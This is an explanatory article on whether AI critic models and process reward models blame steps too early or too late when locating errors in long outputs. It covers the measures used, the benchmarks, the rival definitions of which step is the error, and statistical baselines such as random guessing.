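# Do AI critics blame the wrong step? Early and late bias in locating errors within long outputs

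## What it means for a critic to blame the wrong step

In AI research, a critic is a model that judges another model's output, or its own, and reports what is wrong and where. Developers need critics because language models now produce long pieces of work, such as mathematical proofs, programs, and records of agents that take dozens of actions with software tools. One bad step can spoil everything after it, and anyone fixing the work has to know which step it was. Critics often name the wrong step, and their mistakes may be biased towards steps before or after the real error, or towards particular positions in the text.

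A small example shows what such a miss looks like. A theatre has 18 rows of 14 seats and keeps 5 rows shut. Every open seat sells, adults pay $12, children pay $7, and the takings come to $1,904. How many child tickets did the theatre sell? A model answers in ten steps:

1. The open rows number 18 − 5 = 13.
2. They hold 13 × 14 = 182 seats, so the theatre sold 182 tickets.
3. Let c be the number of child tickets. Adults bought 182 − c.
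4. Adults paid 12 × (182 − c) = 2,148 − 12c.
5. With the children's 7c, the takings are 2,148 − 5c.
6. Setting this equal to 1,904 gives 5c = 244.
7. So c = 48.8.
8. Tickets are whole, so c = 49.
9. Adults bought 182 − 49 = 133 tickets.
10. The theatre sold 49 child tickets.

Step 4 gives 12 × 182 as 2,148, but the correct product is 2,184. Steps 5 and 6 apply valid algebra to the wrong number, and nothing looks odd until step 7 gives a fractional number of children. (The right answer is 56.) The error occurs in step 4 but becomes visible in step 7. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), a paper on locating reasoning errors, draws this distinction in its title.

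Now give the solution to three critics. One objects to step 2, on the ground that some seats may have stayed empty, though the problem rules that out. Another redoes the multiplication and names step 4. The last stops at the 48.8 and names step 7. Signed deviation puts a number on each verdict. It is the critic's step number minus the number of the reference step, the one that human annotators or a panel of models marked as the error:

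- step 2: 2 − 4 = −2, too early
- step 4: 4 − 4 = 0, correct
- step 7: 7 − 4 = +3, too late

Step 4 is the reference here because it is the earliest wrong step, though some other definitions of the error would pick a different one. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, use the same subtraction for models that check their own work. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, also divide the difference by the number of steps, which turns the three verdicts into −0.2, 0 and +0.3 and lets them pool short solutions with long ones.

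A critic has directional bias if the steps it blames tend to fall before or after the true error across many outputs, by more than guessing would produce on the same outputs. A single deviation isn't enough to show this. If the error is at step 4 of ten, a random guess will land after it six times in ten and before it only three times, so a critic that guessed would look "late" without having any tendency to blame later steps.

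It matters whether the critic blames a step that is too early or too late, because the training signal and the repair both act on that step. If the critic blames step 7, the faulty multiplication goes unpenalised and stays in place for the next attempt. If it blames step 2, training penalises a correct step and the repair discards sound work.

### Four kinds of critic

The simplest critic is a general language model with a prompt. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, gave such models a problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs, and had them return the number of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if every paragraph was correct. The model may write out a check of each paragraph first, but its verdict is one number. (The count in ProcessBench starts at 0, so an answer of 2 means the third paragraph. Anyone who mixes that up with a count from 1 will shift every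 deviation by one step, always the same way.)

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of an output, not only its final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained theirs to predict, after the last token of each step, whether that step was correct, so a single pass over a solution yields a probability for every step. As Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPRM*, a conventional PRM scores a step using only the problem and the steps so far; their own model also uses the steps that follow. On the theatre problem, a conventional PRM must score step 4 without the 48.8 that later reveals the error.

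Models can also check their own work. In Samanta and colleagues' set-up, a model writes a solution one step at a time and then receives the full solution with the steps numbered. It is instructed to find the first step whose claims it cannot justify from the problem and the earlier steps, and not to solve the problem again. It returns a step number and a reason. The surrounding program then keeps the steps before that one and has the model continue from there. The kept steps are a clean prefix if they contain no error. The critic that named step 2 leaves a clean prefix of one step, the critic that named step 4 leaves a clean prefix of three, and the critic that named step 7 leaves six steps that include the error.

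The remaining kind is the judge of agent records. It reads the log of a failed run (messages, tool calls and their results) and performs failure attribution, which means naming the step responsible for the failure and, where several agents worked together, the responsible agent. Because this judge is usually given a run already known to have failed, it has to name a step and can't answer "no error".

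### How scores become a single location

A PRM scores each step of a solution, so locating the error requires a rule for picking one step from those scores. The usual rule picks the first step that scores below a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 and counts the solution as fully correct if no step scores below it. Another possible rule picks the step with the lowest score.

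The rule for turning scores into a location can decide whether a miss is early or late. Suppose the error is at step 4 and a PRM gives the ten theatre steps these invented scores: 0.98, 0.91, 0.96, 0.42, 0.58, 0.55, 0.06, 0.15, 0.21, 0.12. If the location is the first step that scores below 0.5, it is step 4. A threshold of 0.3 moves it to step 7, and a threshold of 0.95 moves it to step 2. Picking the lowest score also gives step 7. The same scores can therefore yield an offset of −2, 0 or +3.

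Raising the threshold can only move the blamed step earlier or leave it unchanged, because every step that failed the old threshold still fails the new one. If at least one score falls below the threshold, the lowest-score rule never picks an earlier step than the threshold rule, because the lowest-scoring step also fails and the threshold rule picks the first step that fails. So a finding that a PRM blames early or late partly reflects its threshold. For PRMs with numerical scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that did best on grade-school problems, where flawed solutions averaged about five steps, and also used it on olympiad problems, where they averaged almost nine.

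Prompted models can work this way too, if the prompt asks whether each step is correct and the first "no" is taken as the error's location. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tried this and saw accuracy fall on solutions that contained no mistake. They guessed that each extra check gave the model another chance to flag a correct step. In a flawed solution, wrongly flagging any step before the error makes the reported location too early, even if the critic would have judged the error itself correctly.

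Strong models can still do better when they label each step than when they name the wrong step directly. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the two prompts on competition proofs. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when it named the step directly and 75.7 when the researchers derived the step from its labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers advise testing both prompts on each critic.

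### Three faults that one score hides

Most tests of critics count exact matches, and an exact-match score lumps together failures that have little to do with each other.

A critic may miss the error altogether and pass the solution, which leaves no step number to subtract and no information about direction. Weak critics mostly fail this way on hard material. Pandit and colleagues found that as critics get weaker, they end up accepting nearly every step. Their two summary scores for Llama-3.3-70B on finding the first error imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound proofs and named the right step in about 1% of the flawed ones. Such a critic hardly locates anything, so calling it late would be a mistake.

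Blaming the wrong step is a different failure from accepting a flawed solution or rejecting a sound one. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts it in a separate category, the only one of the paper's categories in which the critic's answer can be too early or too late. It can account for most of a critic's failures. When Zhang and colleagues tested PRM judgement without access to later steps, it located 49.2% of first errors correctly, put 37.6% at the wrong step and missed 13.2%, so about three-quarters of its failures were either early or late. The direction can vary even for the same set of models. Srivatsa and colleagues found that models placed the error much later than it occurred when a student had misread the question, and a little earlier when the student had left out a variable or added one.

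Other critics favour a position in the text whatever it contains. A judge that always names the last step has a deviation of +6 on the theatre problem and 0 on a run that does go wrong at the end, and neither figure depends on what the steps say. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, applied this rule to their agent runs, and it was right 67% to 96% of the time. It did so well because most of those failures were agents giving up, and by convention the labelled step for a give-up is at or near the end of the run. On failures where replaying the run could confirm a decisive step, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

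Their remedy is to score the rules "always first", "always middle" and "always last" on the same runs, subtract the best rule's accuracy from the critic's, and count only the remainder as skill. Judging whether a critic errs early or late needs the same caution, because a critic that habitually blames the same position will seem late on outputs that go wrong early and accurate on outputs that go wrong at that position.

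### First-error labels, from PRM800K to the present

The practice of labelling a solution only as far as its first mistake comes largely from PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It holds 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, each step marked positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM only on labels up to the first incorrect step, for two reasons. First, they wanted a fair comparison with reward models trained on final answers alone. For a wrong solution, both methods reveal that a mistake exists, and step labels add only its location. Second, they wanted to limit the labelling work. Without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already amounts to finding its first mistake, so labelling that step takes almost no extra work.

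Tyen and colleagues tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it, and found that finding it was the main obstacle for the models of 2023. They collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to artificial tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was in the four tasks they labelled. The best model, GPT-4, found the right location 52.87% of the time. But when PaLM 2 was given the true location and regenerated its solution from there, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. When given random locations, it corrected between 5% and 22%.

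ProcessBench made finding the first error a standard test a year later. Zheng and colleagues had experts label 3,400 solutions, adding annotators until three agreed and discarding a solution if no three of five did. This removed about 30% of the material. They asked only for the earliest error because it is debatable whether later steps count as wrong. In steps 5 and 6 of the theatre solution, for example, the algebra is right but the number is wrong. A critic's score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must name the exact step, and its accuracy on sound solutions, where it must report no error. A critic that flags everything or nothing therefore scores badly. On a flawed solution, naming a step one too early lowers the score as much as naming a step six too late.

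Those 2024 results are now out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini already scored 87.9 then, which left reasoning models little room to improve, while the best PRM scored 56.5. The 14-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026 scores 75.8.

Researchers now use harder tests to tell strong critics apart. Hard2Verify, from Pandit and colleagues, consists of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. A PRM that had led on ProcessBench with a score of 78.3 scored only 37.3 on it. By May 2026, the verifiers in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) were catching around 90% of its wrong steps. That is a real advance in detection, but the figure does not measure how well they locate the original mistake. Hard2Verify uses strict labels that count every step that builds on a mistake as wrong. In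 the theatre solution, steps 4 to 10 would all be labelled wrong, so a critic that flagged steps 5 to 10 would catch six of the seven but miss step 4, which caused the rest.

In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test on agents that use tools, the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. Naming the decisive step of a failed run is harder still. According to Naagarajan and Streif, step accuracy was originally 25.5% and 8.8% on the two parts of Who&When, an early benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. *CatchBench* (August 2026) used the same method of questioning judges on its own set of runs. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated trials.

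## Deciding which step counts as the error

In the theatre solution, step 4 is easy to identify as the error because the faulty multiplication is both the first wrong step and the cause of the wrong answer. In agent runs, the first wrong step often isn't the one that causes the failure. An agent may make a mistake and fix it, make another that it never notices, and see its first error message twenty steps later. Researchers have used different steps of such a run as the reference, so a critic can appear late when measured against one and early against another.

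### The rival targets

Tests on mathematics mostly count the earliest false step as the error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its annotators count a step as an error if it commits the agent to something (merely reading a file doesn't), is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. The first such step is the reference, even if the agent later undoes the damage. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained such a step. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also reports errors in 36.9% of successful runs.

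Another target leaves out mistakes that the agent repairs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed agent runs. The reference for each is the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error, meaning one that is relevant to the failure and still unrepaired when the run ends. Later steps that carry out or reveal the error don't count, so if one agent follows another's faulty instruction, the reference is the instruction. The annotators for *AgentRx* (2026) used a similar target. They marked every failure in a run, then picked the earliest one from which the agent did not recover.

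Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, chose the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. This is the target in TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs. Write Hₜ for the first t steps of a run, C(Hₜ) for all the ways the system could continue from there, and Ω for the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reference step is

t* = min { t : Ω(Hₜ ⊕ c) = 0 for every c in C(Hₜ) },

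where ⊕ joins a continuation c to the steps already taken. In the theatre solution this is not step 4. A model that arrives at 48.8 children can still go back and redo the multiplication, so failure isn't certain until it rounds to 49 at the earliest.

Nobody can inspect every continuation, so in practice annotators have to judge when a run is lost. In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues tie that judgement to the agents' roles. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a checking agent lets it pass two steps later. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still be saved until then. Under LongRCA Bench's rules, the blame stays with the step that introduced the error, even if a checker misses it. A critic that blames the step where the fact was invented is therefore correct on LongRCA Bench but two steps early on TraceElephant.

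Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used measurement instead of judgement. They restarted a coding agent many times from points within its own failed runs and counted how often it then succeeded. They define the decisive step as the one at which the agent's chance of success falls the most, and the point of no return as the earliest step from which that chance stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point. In 47 failed runs, the point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step.

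The last candidate is the first visible sign of trouble, such as a failing test or an error message. Few people would call this step the error, but it is worth marking because a critic that looks for symptoms will tend to choose it.

### One run, four answers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, marked three of these points on the same 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. The decisive error is the one that determines the eventual failure, whether or not it came first. Lock-in is the point after which the run did not recover. The third point is the first observable sign, which some runs never showed. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first sign, among runs that showed one, at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

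Subtracting these medians overstates the gap in a typical run. When measured within each run, the gap between the decisive error and lock-in had a median of one step, not five. About 39% of the errors locked in at once, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Zhao and colleagues report a gap of about ten steps between the decisive error and the first sign, but this also comes from comparing medians, so it is only a rough estimate.

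One of their runs shows how far apart the targets can be. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository. The command failed without any message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it was working in the wrong folder, where it wrote every page. At step 23 it tried to save the work to the repository, and Git reported for the first time that there was no repository there.

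In this run the decisive error is also the earliest false step. To separate them, add an invented slip: at step 1 the agent creates a settings file under the wrong name, and at step 4 it renames the file. Two critics, one naming step 2 and the other step 6, then receive these deviations:

| Target | Reference step | Critic names step 2 | Critic names step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest false step | 1 | +1 | +5 |
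| Earliest decisive error left unrepaired | 2 | 0 | +4 |
| Lock-in | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| First visible sign | 23 | −21 | −17 |

The verdict "step 6" falls four steps after the decisive error and 17 steps before the visible sign. TraceElephant's formula might well give another answer. The agent could apparently still have moved its pages into the repository at step 23. If so, failure was not yet inevitable, and by that formula the verdict would be more than 17 steps early.

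### How far people agree

People can share a definition of the error and still disagree about where it is. Zhang and colleagues had 22 graduate students in computer science annotate the LongRCA runs, which have a median length of 145 steps. Two or three students independently annotated 294 of the runs, which gives 310 pairs of answers. The students chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and came within five steps of each other in 50.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

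The students seem to have disagreed mainly about which error was decisive, and much less about where a given error began. When both students blamed the same agent, they named the same step 59.0% of the time, and the median gap between their choices was zero. When they blamed different agents, they named the same step in 3.8% of pairs, and the median gap was 42 steps.

Zhang and colleagues kept labels that matched exactly as the reference, and two experts settled the rest by reviewing the task, the full record, the outcome and the students' written reasons. A final check of every run removed 60 of 1,200 for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. Even so, 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round had only one annotation, so many references began as one person's judgment.

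The researchers also tested whether the choice of annotator affects the scores. They rescored six attribution methods 10,000 times on the 294 runs, each time picking one student's answer per run at random, and the same method had the best exact-step accuracy every time. This is reassuring for accuracy rankings but less so for measuring whether misses are early or late, because moving a reference by more than 20 steps can easily turn an early miss into a late one.

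Other teams report closer agreement, but under easier conditions. Rahman and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.73 on where the first mistake occurred (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A third annotator settled disputes, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. Their software and computer-use runs averaged only about 30 steps. For TraceElephant, three experts reached 0.64 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, before they discussed the uncertain cases and agreed unanimously.

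Zhao and colleagues report the highest agreement, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 across their main labels. But Claude Opus 4.6 first drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two annotators then reviewed the whole run and finalised them. The annotators may have agreed partly because they accepted the same suggestions.

### Whether a failure has one cause

Some of the disagreement may be legitimate. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that a failed run often has several valid causes, and that a test with only one right answer marks reasonable critics wrong. For example, one analyst may expect the agents to search the web first and blame the step where they wrote code instead, while another accepts starting with code and blames a later step.

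The MP-Bench benchmark is built to keep disagreements between experts about which steps contributed to a failure. It contains 289 records of runs by teams of agents. Three experts independently went through every step of every record and marked as many steps as they thought contributed to the failure. For each marked step, they gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%.

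In and colleagues then ranked the steps in each record by how many experts had marked them. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how many runs named them, and compared the two rankings with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most widely marked steps are near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the runs of a hand-designed team of agents, where random rankings scored 0.13. On automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random rankings. The researchers conclude that earlier studies reported near-random performance because they assumed a single correct answer, not because the models lacked ability.

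The numbers support the weaker conclusion that the models clearly find steps that experts also object to. But a score that gives partial credit for a ranked list will be higher than one that requires an exact match, so the contrast with older benchmarks doesn't show how much those benchmarks underrate critics. A step that only one expert marked also may not be a valid alternative cause. The expert could have made a mistake or used a looser standard, and In and colleagues counted votes instead of adjudicating them.

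Other evidence suggests that some failures have no single location. *DoVer* (2025) describes a record from the Who&When benchmark that contains four attempts at one task, with separate errors in different attempts. In 30 of Shen and colleagues' 47 runs, no single step accounted for even half of the total decline in the agent's chance of success. The decline was spread over many steps, and in simulated repeats, the researchers' own procedure found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. A critic that misses the reference step in such a run may not have made a real mistake.

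In practice, a repair program has to choose where to cut the output, and a first-error label has to mark one step, so researchers who accept several causes still add a rule for choosing one. The method in *SIRCA* (2026) returns a set of root causes, with an optional stage that picks one step for tests that allow only one answer. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if replacing it and re-running everything after it can turn the failure into a success, and several steps can meet that condition. *HPFA* (2026) uses a similar condition and picks the earliest step that meets it.

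Picking the earliest step can itself place the reference error too early, because re-running everything after a sound step gives the model a second chance at the steps that follow. If someone rewords step 2 of the theatre solution and the model then multiplies correctly, step 2 counts as the error under a literal reading of the rule, even though it was sound.

Recording the set of plausible causes separately from the place to act makes the two positions compatible. A cautious measure of early or late bias would then count a critic as early only when it names a step before every plausible cause, and as late only when it names a step after all of them.

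### When models supply the reference

Human annotation is slow. A single LongRCA run typically took 30 to 40 minutes. Some researchers therefore let other models choose the reference step, as Samanta and colleagues did with a panel of three. The danger is that a bias common to the critic and the reference disappears from the measurement:

critic − reference = (critic − true step) − (reference − true step).

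If the critic and the panel both tend to blame the first visible sign of an error, and both are three steps late on average, the mean deviation between them is zero and the critic looks unbiased. If the panel is five steps late on average and the critic is still three steps late, the critic looks two steps early.

A larger panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Shen and colleagues gave the same 57 runs to several models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra returned the same answer on 52 of them. The next most similar pair, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3, matched on 21. In a three-model panel containing both GPT-6 models, the third model's answer would rarely change the result.

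Agreement among models is also a poor guide to where the agent's chance of success fell. At 66% of the steps that four strong judges named, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. Shen and colleagues found that the small GPT-6 Luna ranked first among the judges by agreement with models from other lineages, but fourth by how much of the drop occurred around the step it named.

A label may still be correct if the chance of success doesn't fall at the labelled step. If an agent would make the same mistake in almost every continuation, its chance of success is already low before the mistake and has little room to fall. Human labels have the same mismatch. The chance did not fall at five of the ten tested steps that a human annotator had labelled. People avoid a bias that models share, but they also judge a text rather than measure what the agent would have done next.

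Another way to get references without human judgement is to plant the error. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the makers of Who&When Pro inserted an error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. But planted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports cues in this benchmark that help predict the label, so a critic might find the planted step without understanding the failure. Whoever plants the errors also decides how early or late they fall, which affects the score of any critic biased towards a particular position.

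### Choosing the target by its use

The right reference is the step at which the critic's user will act. For training a PRM, that is the earliest false step, judged only from the output up to that point, because training should reward the sound steps before it and a conventional PRM isn't given later steps. For a repair that keeps part of the output, it is the earliest decisive error that the agent hasn't already corrected, since corrected errors can stay. If the developer can restart the agent many times, Shen and colleagues' restart point is a more direct reference. It is the earliest step at which a fresh start with the remaining budget beats carrying on by a chosen margin.

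A monitor that stops hopeless runs has to locate the point of no return. A team that wants to know which safeguard failed can use Chen and colleagues' role rule, while a team listing improvements is better off with all the steps that experts marked. A study of early or late bias should also mark the first visible sign of the error, if there is one, whichever target it uses. If a critic's late verdicts cluster on that step, the developer knows that the critic is flagging symptoms and can try to make it trace them back to their cause.

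## Measuring whether a critic errs early or late

Once every flawed output has a reference step, the measurement begins by counting how often the critic named an earlier step, the reference step, a later step, or no step. False alarms, in which the critic objects to a sound output, need a separate count because there is no reference step to compare with.

The usual scores can't replace these counts. Suppose the error in the theatre solution is at step 4, and one critic names step 1 while another names step 7. Both answers count as wrong under exact accuracy. Both critics have a mean absolute error of three steps, because that measure averages the distances without regard to direction. Both answers count as correct under a "within five steps" score, as would every step except the last in a ten-step solution.

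Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, argue that methods which score each agent step independently place failures too late, because later steps inherit the mistake and look worse than the step that caused it. Their method passes evidence of failure back from later steps to the earlier steps those depend on. On one part of the Who&When benchmark, it found the decisive step in 47.6% of runs, against 39.7% for the best competing method using the same model. This gain is consistent with their explanation, but correcting the same number of early misses would have raised exact accuracy just as much. Comparing signed deviations with and without passing evidence back would show which kind of miss the method corrects.

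### Missed errors

Outputs on which the critic found no error have no deviation to measure, but dropping them changes the mix of error positions if the critic misses errors more often in some places than in others.

If a critic picks a step at random in each of 100 ten-step solutions, half with the error at step 3 and half with it at step 8, it will on average be early 45 times and late 45 times. If it instead accepts 40 of the solutions with the error at step 8 as correct and picks at random in the other 60, it will on average be early 17 times and late 37 times. It is late more often because most of those 60 solutions have more steps after the error than before it, not because it tends to blame later steps.

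Assigning a step number to a missed error can also distort the measured bias. The verifiers that Zhou and colleagues study return −1 for "no error", and subtracting the reference step from that −1 records a missed error as very early blame. Coding a miss as one step past the end makes it very late instead. This makes some sense for a critic that reads step by step and flags an error when it finds one, because it reached the end without flagging anything. Still, the result should be a second figure next to the first, with the number of misses stated separately for early and late errors.

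### The direction of a guess

For an output with n steps and its error at step r, a critic that picks every step equally often has these chances:

- early: (r − 1)/n
- exact: 1/n
- late: (n − r)/n

If a critic picks one of n steps uniformly at random and the error is at step r, its average deviation is (n + 1)/2 − r, where a positive value means late. With ten steps and the error at step 3, the guess is early 20% of the time, late 70% of the time, and 2.5 steps late on average.

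Test sets differ in where their errors lie, so the same guesser can look late on one and early on another. Naagarajan and Streif report that the first error in ProcessBench solutions lies on average 39% to 43% of the way through, depending on the subset. A uniform random guess lands about halfway through on average, so it tends to be late on ProcessBench. The same guess tends to be early on their own customer-service runs, where the labelled step lies 66% to 99% of the way through.

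*Auditing Failure Attribution* reports signed counts that can be compared directly with guessing. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 each read 311 failed runs by an agent playing a text game. Every run had 30 steps and one planted error, on average at about step 9. The last row of the table gives the expected result of guessing uniformly on the same runs.

| | Early | Exact | Late | Late share of wrong answers |
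|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 183 | 87 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28 | 178 | 105 | 79% |
| Uniform guess | 83 | 10 | 218 | 73% |

Most wrong answers from both judges were late, by a median of eight steps, and it would be easy to conclude that these judges favour later steps. But wrong guesses would be late 73% of the time. With 128 and 133 wrong answers, the 95% margins are roughly eight and seven points, so neither judge differs clearly from guessing in direction. (Both were far better than guessing at finding the error.)

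Uniform guessing may be the wrong comparison for a skilled critic, though. Such a critic should mostly miss by a step or two, and about equally often early and late where there is room on both sides. For that critic, 68% late would be a real bias. Near misses should therefore be counted separately. Within two steps of the error, GPT-4.1 was early 15 times and late 18 times, and Claude Sonnet 5 was early 8 times and late 14 times. At three to five steps from the error, GPT-4.1 was early 7 times and late 16 times, and Claude Sonnet 5 was early 11 times and late 26 times.

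The second pair of counts looks more like a bias, but when an error is near the start, the critic cannot pick a step that far before it. In 26 of the runs the error was at step 1, so the critic could not pick an earlier step at all. A fairer count would use only runs with at least five steps before and after the error.

### Rules that always name the same step

A uniform guess is also easy to beat without reading the run. Besides the rules that always name the first, middle or last step, Naagarajan and Streif tested every fixed step number, choosing the best one on half of the runs and scoring it on the other half. On the automatically generated runs in Who&When, always naming the second step was right 26.0% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the best of the other three rules and 25.4% for the benchmark's own best published result. On AFTraj, a benchmark of failed agent runs that *Auditing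 Failure Attribution* also covers, always naming the fourth turn was right in 25.8% of cases, and always naming the first turn was never right.

Researchers have used these rules to judge accuracy, but they are just as useful for judging whether a critic errs early or late. An evaluator can run each rule on the test set, count its early and late misses, and compare them with the critic's. If the critic's counts are close to those of "always name the second step", its bias may come from a habit rather than from misreading.

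### Splitting the results by position and length

The mean signed deviation can't reveal whether a critic names steps without regard to the text. It equals the average step the critic named minus the average reference step, so shuffling the critic's answers among the outputs doesn't change it, even though the shuffled answers no longer have anything to do with the text. A critic could therefore have a mean of +2 whether it read the outputs carefully or not at all.

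Splitting the results by the position of the reference step shows whether a critic's bias is constant or depends on where the error is. When the average step the critic names is plotted against the reference step, a perfect critic follows the diagonal. A critic that is always two steps late gives a parallel line two steps higher. A critic that guesses, or always names the same step, gives a flat line on outputs of equal length, so it is late on early errors and early on late ones.

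Real critics probably fall between the diagonal and the flat line, since they find some errors and guess at others. When Naagarajan and Streif ran two judges on ProcessBench, the steps the judges named were on average 41% to 55% of the way through the solution, slightly later than the actual errors. A mixture of right answers and guesses would explain much of that shift.

Pooling data sets can create an early or late lean in the same way. In *AgentProcessBench*, many of the first errors in two sets of information-seeking tasks occur at step 1, often because the agent called a tool incorrectly. First errors tend to come later in a set of customer-service conversations. A critic's overall lean will depend partly on how many runs come from each set.

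Reports should separate results for short and long outputs, because long outputs leave room for larger deviations. Naagarajan and Streif had GPT-4o judge 39 failed airline-booking runs whose labelled step was usually near the end. GPT-4o found the labelled step in all 7 runs of five steps or fewer but in only 6 of the 32 longer runs. In 18 of those 32, it named one of the first two steps. Researchers who divide deviations by length should also report them in steps, because repair programs discard work by the step.

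### How close is a near miss?

The distance data from Srivatsa and colleagues show how much chance can contribute. The researchers asked six models to find the first wrong step in two sets of flawed solutions to mathematics problems. VtG contains 1,002 attempts at grade-school problems, with a median of five steps. The PRM800K test set contains 2,077 solutions to harder problems, with a median of twelve. Srivatsa and colleagues report that 45% to 60% of wrong predictions on VtG fell within one step of the error, compared with about 25% on PRM800K, where nearly 50% fell within two. They conclude that the models' predictions "remain close".

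On short solutions, even a wrong prediction is often close to the error. The median error in VtG is at step 3. If a five-step solution has its error there, two of the four wrong answers (steps 2 and 4) are next to it, so a random wrong guess is within one step of the error 50% of the time.

A random guess is more likely to land within one step of the error in that example than in the whole data set, which includes longer solutions and errors at the first or last step. Srivatsa and colleagues' random baseline landed within one step 31.9% of the time on VtG and 17.5% on PRM800K. These percentages appear to be out of all guesses, including exact hits, whereas the models' percentages are out of wrong predictions only. The baseline hits the exact step 18.3% of the time on VtG and should hit each neighbouring step about as often, which fits 31.9% of all guesses. Dividing by the share of guesses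 that were wrong gives the chance figures below. The model figures cover three Llama models and GPT-4o, across the prompts tested.

| | Within one step: models | Within one step: chance | Within two steps: models | Within two steps: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VtG | 48–61% | 39% | 78–85% | 68% |
| PRM800K | 23–31% | 19% | 38–49% | 36% |

So these four models' wrong predictions are only slightly closer to the error than guesses would be. The other two models don't fit this pattern on PRM800K. Qwen2.5-72B-Math placed 38% to 49% of its wrong predictions within one step of the error, and LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a Google model for tutoring, placed 62% to 67% there. LearnLM's figure is too high to be chance. Its near misses are ordinary imprecision if they fall on both sides of the error, but if nearly all fall on one side, the model may be numbering or dividing the steps differently from the annotators.

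Srivatsa and colleagues found that models, pooled across all prompts, place the error too late when a student has misread the question. The models showed no early or late bias on calculation and unit-conversion mistakes. The misreading result needs to be compared with random guessing on the same solutions, because if students tend to misread the question in their first step or two, random guesses would also be late. A uniform random guess would be 0.7 steps late on average across all of VtG and 1.3 steps late across PRM800K.

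### How many misses it takes

Only a critic's misses show whether it errs early or late, so testing an accurate critic takes a large set of flawed outputs. A study needs about 190 misses for an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split between late and early misses, compared with the 50–50 split expected from an unbiased critic. A critic that is right 85% of the time would have to judge nearly 1,300 flawed outputs to miss that often. With 200 solutions, Hard2Verify is too small to reliably detect a moderate bias in the best critics tested on it.

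Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole tasks, because several runs of one task may go wrong in the same way. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this 10,000 times for each interval. When Naagarajan and Streif compare published results with the best fixed rule, they also choose that rule again in each resample, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the baseline.

The reference steps are also noisy. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), six annotators independently marked the first false step in 18 pieces of model reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43.4% on the exact step and 64.3% to within one step. A critic that is often one step off may therefore be no less precise than a person.

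This noise can also make a critic look biased in one direction. If the true error is at step 1 but the annotator marks a later step, a critic that correctly names step 1 gets a negative deviation and appears to err early. When two people have annotated the same outputs, researchers should report the signed gap between their labels alongside the critic's signed deviation.

### Changing the output to find the cause

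If an early or late bias remains after these checks, researchers can look for its cause by changing one feature of an output, leaving the error as it is, and seeing whether the critic blames a different step.

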